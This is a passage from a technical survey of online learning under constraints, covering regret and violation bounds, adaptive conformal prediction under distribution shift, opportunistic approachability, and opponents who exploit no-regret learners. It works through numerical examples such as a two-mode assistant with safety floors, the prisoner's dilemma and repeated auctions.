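In this later work, the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a bounded convex set, such as the set of its mixed actions. The adversary then reveals a convex loss function $f_t$ and a convex constraint function $g_t$, and the learner violates the constraint if $g_t(x_t)>0$. The benchmark is the point $x^*$ with the lowest total loss among all points $x$ in the set with $g_t(x)\le0$ for every $t$.

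In the two-by-two game, a mixed action has a non-positive expected cost against both columns only if it uses the top row at most half the time. The best such action earns $(1-q)/2$ once the second column has appeared. The three standards compare as follows:

| Share of second column | Best reward in hindsight | Highest guarantee | Best action feasible in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
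| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with no regret against the new benchmark may therefore earn only a quarter of the best reward achievable in hindsight. A developer who reads that an algorithm has "no regret under adversarial constraints" needs to check which benchmark the regret is measured against.

The benchmark can be less restrictive if the constraints are random. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) assumes that every $g_t$ is drawn independently from one unknown distribution, while an adversary chooses the losses without seeing the draws. The benchmark then only has to meet the constraint in expectation. Suppose a random half of the assistant's traffic is hostile, the safety floor is the only constraint, and each strict answer adds the same fixed loss. The best benchmark that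 meets the floor in every round uses strict mode with probability 0.75, but a probability of 0.625 is enough to meet it in expectation. The less restrictive benchmark makes the guarantee stronger, but it requires the traffic to be random.

Another option is to keep the more demanding benchmark and accept part of its reward. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the best earlier methods for adversarial losses and constraints compete with a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the optimal reward, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some strategy can satisfy the constraints. With a margin of 0.25, the guarantee is only one fifth of the optimum.

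### Signed and hard violation

The omniprediction bounds limited signed violation, $\sum_t g_t(x_t)$, in which slack cancels breaches. Hard violation, $\sum_t\max(g_t(x_t),0)$, counts only the breaches. For example, suppose an agent has these constraint values over ten rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_t(x_t)$ | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

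The agent breaches the constraint in five rounds, by 8 in total. The slack in the other five rounds also adds up to 8, so the agent's signed violation is 0 and its hard violation is 8.

Approachability controls signed violation because it concerns averages. The every-round benchmark makes it possible to control hard violation too. In the two-by-two game, when the columns alternate, always playing the top row achieves the best reward in hindsight with no signed violation, but its hard violation over 1,000 rounds is 500.

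A measure in between is the largest signed violation over any stretch of consecutive rounds, which is 3 in the example. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) uses this measure for problems with constraints but no reward. The benchmark must satisfy the constraints in total over every window of $S$ consecutive rounds, and the algorithm keeps the largest violation over any stretch to order $\sqrt{ST}$ without knowing $S$.

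This covers cases that the every-round benchmark excludes. No fixed probability of strict mode meets both of the assistant's floors on every request. But if benign and hostile requests alternate, a probability of 0.7 meets both floors over every pair of requests, so $S$ is 2. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is then about 1,400. If the requests alternate in blocks of 1,000, $S$ is 2,000 and the bound rises to about 45,000, or 0.045 per round.

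### How much regret and violation remain

*Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) began the study of this kind of problem, with constraints that are fixed and known in advance. Standard methods move the learner back to the nearest feasible point after every step, which is slow when the feasible set has a complicated shape. To save computing time, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang let the learner breach the constraints in some rounds if the signed total of the violations stays small.

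They first proved that a constant penalty for breaches fails, because for any penalty weight, some sequence of losses makes either the regret or the violation grow in proportion to $T$. Their algorithm adjusts the weight according to the breaches so far, and achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ and violation of order $T^{3/4}$. A modified version ends with no signed violation but has regret of order $T^{3/4}$. A different method, for linear constraints, keeps both regret and violation at order $T^{2/3}$.

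Constraints that change arbitrarily are harder to handle. As Sinha and Vaze recount, Michael Neely and Hao Yu achieved order $\sqrt T$ for both quantities in 2017 by assuming Slater's condition, the strict feasibility condition from omniprediction. It requires that some action satisfy every constraint with a margin $\eta>0$ in every round. Bounds of this kind are inversely proportional to $\eta$, so they are 100 times as large for a margin of 0.01 as for a margin of 1. The condition also cannot hold when the constraint function is the hard violation $\max(g_t,0)$, which is never negative. Hengquan Guo and colleagues removed the condition in 2022, but their violation bound was of order $T^{3/4}$.

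Sinha and Vaze brought hard violation down to order $\sqrt T\log T$ without Slater's condition, while keeping regret at $\sqrt T$. Let $Q_t$ be the hard violation so far, after scaling. Their learner takes a gradient step on the combined loss

$$f_t(x)+\lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}\max(g_t(x),0),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{2\sqrt T}.$$

The benchmark never breaches a constraint, so it never incurs the penalty. The proof depends on the every-round requirement at this point. Standard bounds for gradient steps then give, with $\Phi(Q)=e^{\lambda Q}-1$,

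$$\Phi(Q_T)+\text{Regret}_T\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\Phi(Q_T)+1\big)+\sqrt T.$$

Since $\Phi$ is never negative, regret is at most about $\sqrt T$. Regret also cannot be below $-T/2$ in these units, so $\Phi(Q_T)$ is at most of order $T$. Because $\Phi$ grows exponentially, $Q_T$ is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

If breaches are scaled so that none can exceed 1, the explicit bounds for a million rounds are about 2,000 for regret and 60,800 for hard violation, or about 0.06 per round. The penalty starts very low, and the constraint doesn't have as much weight as the loss until hard violation reaches about 30,400.

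This algorithm requires the length of the run as an input. After the first 10,000 rounds of a million-round run, its bound on violation is still 60,800, more than 10,000 rounds could produce. Sarkar and Sinha give an algorithm whose penalty changes over time, so that at every round $t$ regret is of order $\sqrt t$ and hard violation is of order $\sqrt t$ up to logarithmic factors. But the constants in their proof are so large that, on the same scale, the bound on violation falls below the largest possible total only after about four million rounds.

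Sinha and Vaze also proved that an adversary can force both regret and hard violation to be of order $\sqrt T$, but their proof requires a problem with at least as many dimensions as rounds. Violation can be much lower when the problem has few dimensions. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) studies an algorithm that, after each gradient step, moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far.

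If the learner chooses a single number, such as the probability of strict mode, the values that satisfy all the constraints so far form an interval. When a new constraint puts the learner a distance $p$ outside the feasible set, it shortens this interval by at least $p$. The sum of these distances cannot exceed the interval's original length, so hard violation stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

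In two dimensions, the feasible points form a flat region. A cut of depth $p$ and width $w$ reduces its area by at least $pw/2$ and its perimeter by at least $\sqrt{p^2+w^2/4}-w/2$. For a given depth, a wide cut removes more area but less perimeter than a narrow one. If $w$ is at least $p$, the product of the two reductions is at least $p^3/4$. Since the region starts with a limited area and perimeter, the total depth of $T$ cuts grows at most like $T^{1/3}$. The explicit bound for a million rounds is 400 on the scale used above. Researchers had widely believed that $\sqrt T$ was the minimum in two or more dimensions for an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$.

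A developer who cares more about breaches than about reward can also accept higher regret in exchange for smaller violations. *Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) lets the developer choose an exponent $\beta$ between one half and 1. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension, regret is of order $T^\beta$ and hard violation is of order $T^{1-\beta}$. The general method needs computing time of order $T^d$ per round in $d$ dimensions, but the paper also gives a fast version for functions whose slopes change gradually.

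The main results are as follows, with violation for a million rounds calculated without constants or hidden logarithmic factors:

| Source | Constraints and assumptions | Regret | Violation | Violation for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Fixed and known | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$, signed | 31,600 |
| Neely and Yu | Adversarial, Slater's condition | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$, signed | 1,000 |
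| Guo and colleagues | Adversarial | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$, hard | 31,600 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | Adversarial | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}\log T$, hard | 13,800 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2025, $\beta=3/4$ | Adversarial | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/4}$, hard | 32 |
| Balasundaram and colleagues | Adversarial, two dimensions | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/3}$, hard | 100 |
| Yu and colleagues | Random | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}\log T$, signed | 13,800 |

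All the rows with adversarial constraints use the every-round benchmark. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues also matches the 2024 rates for hard violation when the constraints are adversarial. These theorems assume that the learner sees the exact constraint function after each round, whereas *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) concerns noisy observations.

Sinha and Vaze tested their 2024 algorithm by training a small neural network to detect credit card fraud. The data contained 284,807 transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The network learned to recognise legitimate transactions under the constraint that it give every fraud a probability close to 1. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks frauds above legitimate transactions, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The bounds do not apply to this test because the functions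 are not convex for a neural network.

### Keeping the average safe at every stage

A guarantee about long-run averages allows the average to be unacceptable early on. *Approachability with Constraints* deals with a learner whose average must approach a target set $A$ and, with certainty, stay in a safe region $D$ after every round.

Two conditions are necessary. The overlap of $A$ and $D$, including their boundaries, must be approachable, and the learner must have a safe action, whose payoff is in $D$ whatever the adversary does. Without a safe action, the first round could take the average out of $D$. If $D$ is convex and does not include its boundary, the two conditions are also sufficient.

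The learner follows an ordinary approachability strategy until its average comes within $3/t$ of the boundary of $D$, then plays the safe action until the average is further away. When payoffs are scaled to be at most 1, a single round moves the average by at most about $2/t$, so the average cannot cross this buffer in one round. The approachability strategy ignores the rounds with the safe action. If the safe action's payoffs are at least $\delta$ away from the boundary, the learner needs it in only on the order of $\sqrt t/\delta$ of the first $t$ rounds. The average therefore still approaches the target at the usual $1/\sqrt t$ rate.

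The two-mode assistant has no safe action for its pair of floors. Suppose the developer also lets it refer requests to a person, which gives a surplus of 0.2 on both measurements whatever the traffic. The assistant can then keep both averages above their floors from the first round. It needs 16 referrals before it can risk one open answer, because it would lose 3 points of safety if the request were hostile. Because the two modes can approach the floors without referrals, the share of requests it refers falls towards zero over time.

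The safe region has to exclude its boundary. Otherwise, a safe action might only meet the floors, with no surplus. If every referral left the assistant exactly on its floors, it could never build a reserve, and the first bad draw in another mode would push an average below its floor.

### What can still go wrong in one round

A constraint on average safety does little to protect any single request, even if it holds at every stage. The longer an agent has behaved well, the more bad rounds it can have before its average falls below the floor. Suppose the assistant has an average safety surplus of 0.05 after 10,000 rounds, or 500 points in total. It could then give open answers to 166 hostile requests in a row and still be above the floor on average.

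Bounds on hard violation prevent good rounds from offsetting bad ones, but they limit only the total violation. A bound of 400 over a million rounds allows 400 breaches of the largest possible size, at any time. When $x_t$ is a mixed action, the bound also covers only its expected cost. In the two-by-two game, an even mixture of rows has an expected cost of 0 against the second column, so it counts as zero hard violation even though the row the learner draws breaks the constraint half the time.

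To avoid every breach, the learner needs to know something about the next constraint before it acts. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violation when constraints change slowly, because past constraints then predict the next one well. If $V$ is the total change in the losses and constraints, regret is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the better of two cases. If the constraints can change abruptly, the learner has to use actions that are safe under every condition. The assistant would then have to stay in strict mode permanently to meet its safety floor, which leaves helpfulness one point below its own floor whenever the traffic is benign.

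## Environments that change over time

Approachability guarantees cover changing conditions because they hold for every sequence the adversary could choose. The assistant with two modes can bring its averages up to both floors whether hostile traffic stays level, rises steadily or comes in waves. But these averages are taken since the first round, so the guarantee does not cover how quickly the learner recovers after a sudden change or how well it does within a particular week. It also does not establish whether the learner can beat the worst case when conditions are mild.

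Much of the work on these questions comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's single guess into a range of plausible values. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and the developer wants a range that contains the true value 90 per cent of the time. The developer sorts 104 past errors by size and extends the range on either side of the forecast by the 95th smallest. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 105 errors is equally likely, the range contains the true value with probability 95/105, or about 90.5 per cent. If demand becomes harder to forecast, exchangeability fails and the range may miss the true value far more often.

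### Adjusting the error level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the forecaster correct itself. In round $t$ it uses the range that would have missed a share $\alpha_t$ of past errors. It then updates this level by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.005. The referral threshold that illustrated gradient equilibrium followed the same kind of rule.

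Like that threshold, the level can't drift far. Below 0, the range contains every possible value, which guarantees a hit, and above 1 it is empty, which guarantees a miss. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. The total excess of misses over the target is the level's net fall divided by $\gamma$, which gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

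If the level starts at 0.1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the forecaster misses between 81 and 119 times, whatever the data. The error shrinks like $1/T$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt T$ because the forecaster can always force a hit by predicting everything or a miss by predicting nothing.

The same argument limits the excess over any stretch of rounds to $(1+2\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 22 misses here. Any 1,000 consecutive rounds therefore contain at most 122 misses, but 100 consecutive rounds could contain 32.

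A smaller step keeps the level steadier but slows recovery. Suppose demand suddenly becomes so erratic that only a range containing every possible value is wide enough. With a step of 0.05, the level takes three misses to fall from 0.1 to below 0. With a step of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it takes 23, and the bound after 1,000 rounds is a weak 0.18. In a simplified model of drifting data, they derive a best step of $\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the average distance the ideal level moves per round. This formula gives a step of 0.05 when the ideal level moves an average of 0.00125 per round, and a step of 0.005 when it moves a hundred times more slowly. The developer rarely knows $\delta$ beforehand.

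Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90 per cent, while a version with a fixed level failed clearly on four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 US election count in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. The fixed version's coverage dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, but the adaptive version's did not.

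### Guarantees for parts of the sequence

Predictions can have good coverage without being useful. A forecaster that gives a range containing every possible value on 90 per cent of rounds, and an empty range on the rest, will have 90 per cent coverage on any data. The adaptive method can behave similarly. In the erratic case above, with a step of 0.05, it settles into a repeating cycle of nine rounds in which the range contains every possible value, then one miss.

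One remedy is to require low regret as well. The loss is again the pinball loss, which penalises a range for being too narrow and, less heavily, for being too wide. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that this requirement rules out the all-or-nothing forecaster, whose regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even on simple data.

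A forecaster can have no regret over the whole run and still perform badly for part of it. In one of their examples, the range has to extend 1 unit from the forecast in the first half of the run and 100 units in the second. The best fixed choice for 90 per cent coverage is 100 units, so a forecaster that always uses 100 has no regret over the whole run. But its ranges in the first half are 100 times as wide as necessary, and its regret over that half alone is 9.9 per round.

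Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, aim for low regret over every interval of a given length. Their forecaster runs several copies of the adaptive method with different step sizes and picks among them at random, favouring those with low recent losses. It also gives every copy a small share of the weight in each round, so a copy with a poor record can regain weight quickly when conditions change. An earlier method of this kind weighted all past rounds about equally, so it could be slow to increase its step size after a long calm period.

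Bhatnagar and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt k$ over every stretch of $k$ rounds, for all lengths $k$ at once. Their algorithm starts a new copy in every round and gives it a limited lifetime. Most copies are short-lived, but those started in rounds divisible by a high power of two last much longer. At any time, some copy has run almost entirely on recent data, and the number of active copies grows only with $\log t$. In tests on time series and on images with changing distortions, the algorithm had better coverage within short windows and smaller prediction sets than earlier methods. However, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still describes most existing methods as slow to adapt.

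### Coverage and length together

Pinball regret measures the length of the ranges only indirectly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2025) makes length a separate requirement. In its repeated game, the learner picks an error level and the adversary picks where the new error ranks among the past ones. The payoff vector records whether the range missed and how long it was. The target set contains the vectors with a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ and an average length of at most $\ell$.

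Only a trivial $\ell$ can be guaranteed against every adversary. Suppose the widest range is 100 units long and the adversary always picks a value that only this range contains. To cover 90 per cent of rounds, the learner must use the widest range at least that often, so its average length is at least 90. The response condition therefore fails for any $\ell$ below 90, and the all-or-nothing forecaster already averages exactly 90.

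Their algorithm, BO-ACI, gets shorter ranges when the data allow it. It works as follows:

1. A calibrated forecaster gives a probability for each rank the next error could have.
2. The learner picks the highest error level at which the forecast probability of a miss is at most $\alpha$, and outputs the corresponding range.
3. After seeing the true value, the learner passes the error's actual rank to the forecaster.

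Calibration keeps the forecasts close, on average, to the pattern that the data really follow. With exchangeable data, for instance, all ranks are equally likely and the forecasts approach equal probabilities, so the learner ends up using the standard range. With 104 past errors and a 10 per cent target, the long-run results are:

| Relation of new errors to past ones | Average length of the ranges |
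|---|---|
| Exchangeable | Set by the 95th smallest past error |
| Nearly exchangeable | At most that set by the 96th smallest |
| From one different but stable distribution | The shortest available range that covers 90 per cent of the new errors |
| Arbitrary | No useful limit |

The miss rate is at most 10 per cent in every row. The third row also requires a technical condition that excludes borderline cases. "Nearly exchangeable" is a strict condition, because the probabilities of the 105 ranks must differ from equal ones by less than 1/105 in total, except in a vanishing share of rounds. According to Principato and Stoltz, no earlier method was known to combine coverage on arbitrary data with the standard length on exchangeable data. An analysis they cite found that the original adaptive method's ranges on exchangeable data are longer than necessary by an amount proportional to its step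 size.

These results hold only in the limit. Principato and Stoltz give $T^{-1/(1+n)}$ as an achievable rate for calibration with $n$ possible ranks. With 105 ranks, halving a bound of this form takes $2^{106}$ times as many rounds, so the bound has no practical value.

Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, compares the length of prediction ranges with that of the best fixed range in hindsight. If the data arrive in random order, an algorithm can match that length over $T$ rounds with coverage only about $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ below the target. If the order is arbitrary, the algorithm must trade length against coverage. When no range may be more than $\mu$ times as long as the best fixed one, and the shortest useful length is a fraction $w$ of the whole scale, the number of misses can exceed the target by a factor of order $\log(1/w)/\log\mu$. For $w=0.001$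 and $\mu=5$, this ratio is about 4.3.

The factor is the number of scales the learner may have to search through. If the data stay in a tiny region and then start to fall outside it, the learner cannot tell whether these misses are the few the target permits or the start of a wider pattern. It may use up all its permitted misses before it widens the range, and then have to do the same at the next scale.

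Srinivas also proves that no single algorithm is best for both orders. Any algorithm with a useful limit on length for arbitrary sequences must miss too often on some purely random data. BO-ACI is consistent with this result because its limit on length for arbitrary sequences is trivial.

### Opportunistic approachability

BO-ACI is an instance of opportunistic approachability, which Andrey Bernstein and colleagues introduced in 2014. The learner starts with a reply $x^*(y)$ to every mix of conditions $y$. If the adversary's mixes all lie in some convex set $Q$, the learner's average payoff must approach

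$$S(Q)=\operatorname{conv}\{\,r(x^*(y),y): y\in Q\,\},$$

the smallest convex set that contains the payoffs of those replies. The learner does not know $Q$, or even that the adversary is keeping to a pattern.

Suppose each round for the two-mode assistant is an hour of traffic, after which the assistant learns what share was hostile. The developer raises both floors by 0.2, which makes the pair unapproachable. But the assistant still has an acceptable reply when the hostile share is at most 16 per cent or at least 72 per cent. If the share stays below 16 per cent every hour, an opportunistic learner meets the raised floors in the limit. For mixes with no acceptable reply, the developer can let $x^*(y)$ be the reply that comes closest to the floors.

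The convexity of $Q$ matters. Suppose each hour's hostile share is 10 per cent with probability 4/7 and 80 per cent otherwise. If the assistant knew each hour's share in advance, it would have an acceptable reply in every hour. Since it doesn't, its expected payoffs are the same as with 40 per cent hostile traffic, and at that share it cannot meet the raised floors.

Other approachability methods can also do better when the environment is mild. Mannor and colleagues point out that on easy sequences the average can get much closer to an unreachable target than the worst-case distance, although they distinguish this from opportunistic approachability.

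Bernstein and colleagues' method relied on calibrated forecasts, so it was slow when the conditions had many dimensions. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) had presented an algorithm for ordinary approachability that avoids forecasts. It needs only the replies $x^*(y)$ and still achieves the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, but it does not extend directly to an unknown $Q$. Methods that choose halfspaces have a similar difficulty, because the learner can't tell which halfspaces contain $S(Q)$ until it knows $Q$.

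Marinov, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability*, solve this by dividing the rounds into blocks and using two no-regret algorithms:

1. At the start of a block, the outer algorithm sets weights on the measurements.
2. During the block, the inner algorithm chooses actions that score well under those weights.
3. At the end, the learner averages the adversary's mixes over the block and calculates the payoff that $x^*$ would have earned against this average. Since $Q$ is convex, it contains the average, so the payoff is in $S(Q)$.
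4. The outer algorithm receives the difference between the block's actual average payoff and this benchmark, and adjusts the weights.

With $L$ blocks, the outer algorithm contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt L$ and the inner one about $1/\sqrt{T/L}$. Setting $L=\sqrt T$ makes these equal and gives a total error of order $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.03 after a million rounds, compared with 0.001 for ordinary approachability. A version that may need far more computing time achieves $T^{-1/3}$, or 0.01. If the adversary's mixes have at most two dimensions, as in the assistant example, where a single number describes the traffic, another algorithm achieves the usual $1/\sqrt T$. Marinov and colleagues leave open whether the $1/\sqrt T$ rate is possible in general.

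They also cover adversaries that occasionally leave the pattern. If a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds falls outside $Q$, the error grows by order $(\varepsilon d)^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the learner's action set. For $d=1$, one round in a thousand outside $Q$ adds about 0.1, so even rare departures weaken the guarantee quickly.

### Between random and hostile conditions

In the random-order model, the adversary chooses the conditions, but they arrive in random order. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, place it between independent random draws and an unrestricted adversary. They use a deliberately artificial example to show that an algorithm designed for independent draws can fail in this model.

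The algorithm plays its first action until a loss value repeats, then switches to a no-regret method. If the losses are independent draws from a million possible values, a repeat usually appears within about 1,250 rounds, as in the birthday problem. But if the adversary uses each of the million values exactly once, no repeat appears. The algorithm then plays the first action for all million rounds and loses about 0.5 per round, even when another action would have lost nothing.

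The remedy works for a wide range of algorithms. The learner divides time into blocks that double in length. Before each block, it draws independent samples from its past data, with replacement, and trains the original algorithm on them without incurring real losses. It then plays the resulting mixture of actions throughout the block.

When rounds arrive in random order, a learner with fixed budgets and an action that uses none of them can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ without ever exceeding a budget. When an adversary also controls the order, it can be impossible to keep both regret and violation low, as in the earlier two-by-two game. That adversary relied on long runs of one column, which shuffling breaks up. A developer who trains an agent on stored data can therefore get the benefit of random order by shuffling the data.

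*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* deals with constraints that are mostly stable but sometimes corrupted. For each constraint, it sums the distance between the actions' expected constraint values and the best-fitting fixed values over all rounds. The corruption $C$ is the largest of these sums. Changes in the losses do not count toward $C$, so an adversary may choose the losses freely.

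If the learner sees the losses and constraint values of all actions after each round, both regret and hard violation are of order $\sqrt T+C$, up to logarithmic factors, even if it does not know $C$. The benchmark has to meet the constraints only in total, not in every round. As $C$ grows, the guarantee weakens gradually instead of dropping at once to a fraction of the optimal reward.

It weakens much faster when the learner sees only the results of the action it took. Hard violation is still of order $\sqrt T+C$, but regret is of order $\sqrt T+C\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, without constants and logarithms, the bounds per round are:

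| Corruption $C$ | Regret and violation, all actions visible | Regret, only the chosen action visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | No useful bound |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | No useful bound |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | No useful bound |

This measure suits scattered disturbances, such as occasional faulty readings, better than lasting shifts. If one action's constraint value rises by 0.1 halfway through the million rounds and stays there, $C$ is 50,000 and the bound with all actions visible is about 0.05 per round, even though the constraints changed only once. A learner with guarantees for every stretch of rounds would treat the two halves as separate problems, each with stable conditions.

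## Opponents who anticipate the learner

An opponent with its own goals may know the learner's algorithm and plan the best attack many rounds ahead. Approachability guarantees already cover such an opponent, so the assistant with two modes still reaches both floors in the long run.

A no-regret guarantee also holds, but it means less, because it ignores how the opponent would have reacted to other actions.

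### Low regret with low reward

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The opponent uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous action.

Whatever action the opponent takes in a round, defecting earns the learner at least 1 more than cooperating. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to the learner's regret towards "always defect", so a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds. A tit-for-tat opponent defects in reply, so the learner earns about 1 per round. Steady cooperation would earn 3 per round but incur a regret of 2 per round, because defecting would have earned 5 if the opponent had kept cooperating.

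Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use the same example with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2 in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. They point out that two players who minimise regret end up defecting, although they would earn three times as much if both played tit-for-tat.

All approachability guarantees hold here. The opponent could defect in every round, so the highest average payoff the learner can guarantee is 1, which it secures by always defecting.

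Policy regret measures the loss because it accounts for the opponent's reactions. Over 1,000 rounds, constant defection earns 1,004 and constant cooperation earns 3,000, so a learner that always defects has a policy regret of 1,996 but no ordinary regret.

The block method of Arora and colleagues, which repeats each action until the opponent has forgotten the earlier ones, works well in this game. With blocks of 100 rounds, a learner that switches from defecting to cooperating earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 99, an average of 2.97. If it switches from cooperating to defecting, it averages 1.04. A learner that compares these averages will learn to cooperate.

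It can be impossible to keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves this with an environment that remembers the learner's last two actions. If those actions differ, the learner earns 0 whatever it does next. If they are the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for changing it. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 per round, the most the learner can sustain, but its ordinary regret is also 1/2 per round because a different action would always have earned 1. A learner that alternates between two actions soon earns nothing, yet its ordinary regret stays bounded because every alternative would also have earned nothing. Arora and colleagues had warned that an algorithm can lower its regret in this way, by making the alternatives look bad.

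The conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning that each player's next mixed action would hardly change if a few of the other player's recent moves had been different. Both players then also have low policy regret, measured against having played a fixed action for a limited number of recent rounds. Exponential weights is stable in this sense, but tit-for-tat is not, because a single action by the learner reverses its next move.

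These results compare the learner with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues propose repeated policy regret, which compares the learner with strategies that also react to the history of play and may change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low repeated policy regret. In the worst case, however, this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless both sides' strategies depend only weakly on the distant past. Liu and colleagues give algorithms for restricted cases, such as opponents whose strategies change slowly. In their experiments, minimising this regret led to more cooperation and higher payoffs in games such as Stag Hunt, where players gain most by cooperating but risk a loss if the other does not.

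### Exploiting a no-regret learner

An opponent can also profit from knowing how a no-regret learner learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell below shows the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0.1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
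| Bottom | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) |

Suppose first that the opponent commits to one mixed action and the learner plays the best reply to it. If the opponent uses Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round. If the opponent uses Bottom at most half the time, no column gives it a positive average. The opponent's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a mixed action, is therefore 0.

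It can do much better by changing its play. Suppose the learner always picks the column with the highest total payoff so far, and the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

In the first half, Left's total rises to 50 while Mid's falls to −500. After the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, but Mid needs all 500 to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, even though Mid would have earned 1 in each of them.

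The opponent earns 0.9 per round. The learner earns 0 overall but has no regret, because Mid and Right would also have earned 0 and Left would have earned −450. Its average payoff has not fallen below any floor it could guarantee either, since the highest such floor in this game is 0. Deng and colleagues let the 0.1 in the table shrink as the game gets longer, which brings the opponent's gain close to 1 per round.

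The same attack works against every mean-based algorithm, meaning one that rarely picks an action whose running total is well below the best. Exponential weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The running totals largely determine what such a learner does next, so an opponent can steer the learner by controlling the totals. Deng and colleagues describe the best attack as the solution to a control problem, but leave open how to compute it.

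*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) had found the same weakness in auctions. In its example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 0.25 in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 150 over 600 rounds. Suppose instead the seller gives the item away for 300 rounds and then charges 1, and the buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate total for each value.

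When the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer, buying builds up a surplus of 75 during the free rounds and then loses 0.75 per round, so the buyer keeps buying at a loss until round 400. When it is worth 1/2, the surplus lasts until the end. The seller therefore sells in every round from 301 to 400 and in about half of the remaining 200 rounds, and earns 200. By offering more possible bids, it can earn almost 300, the item's entire value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers.

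The attack may matter in practice, since Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders for advertisements on the search engine Bing behaved in a way consistent with no-regret learning. A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth is harder to exploit, but in the same example a seller can still earn 175 by lowering the minimum bid over time. Braverman and colleagues also defend the buyer's persistence, arguing that a buyer who has just met a high price can't know whether it will last.

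### Swap regret and menus

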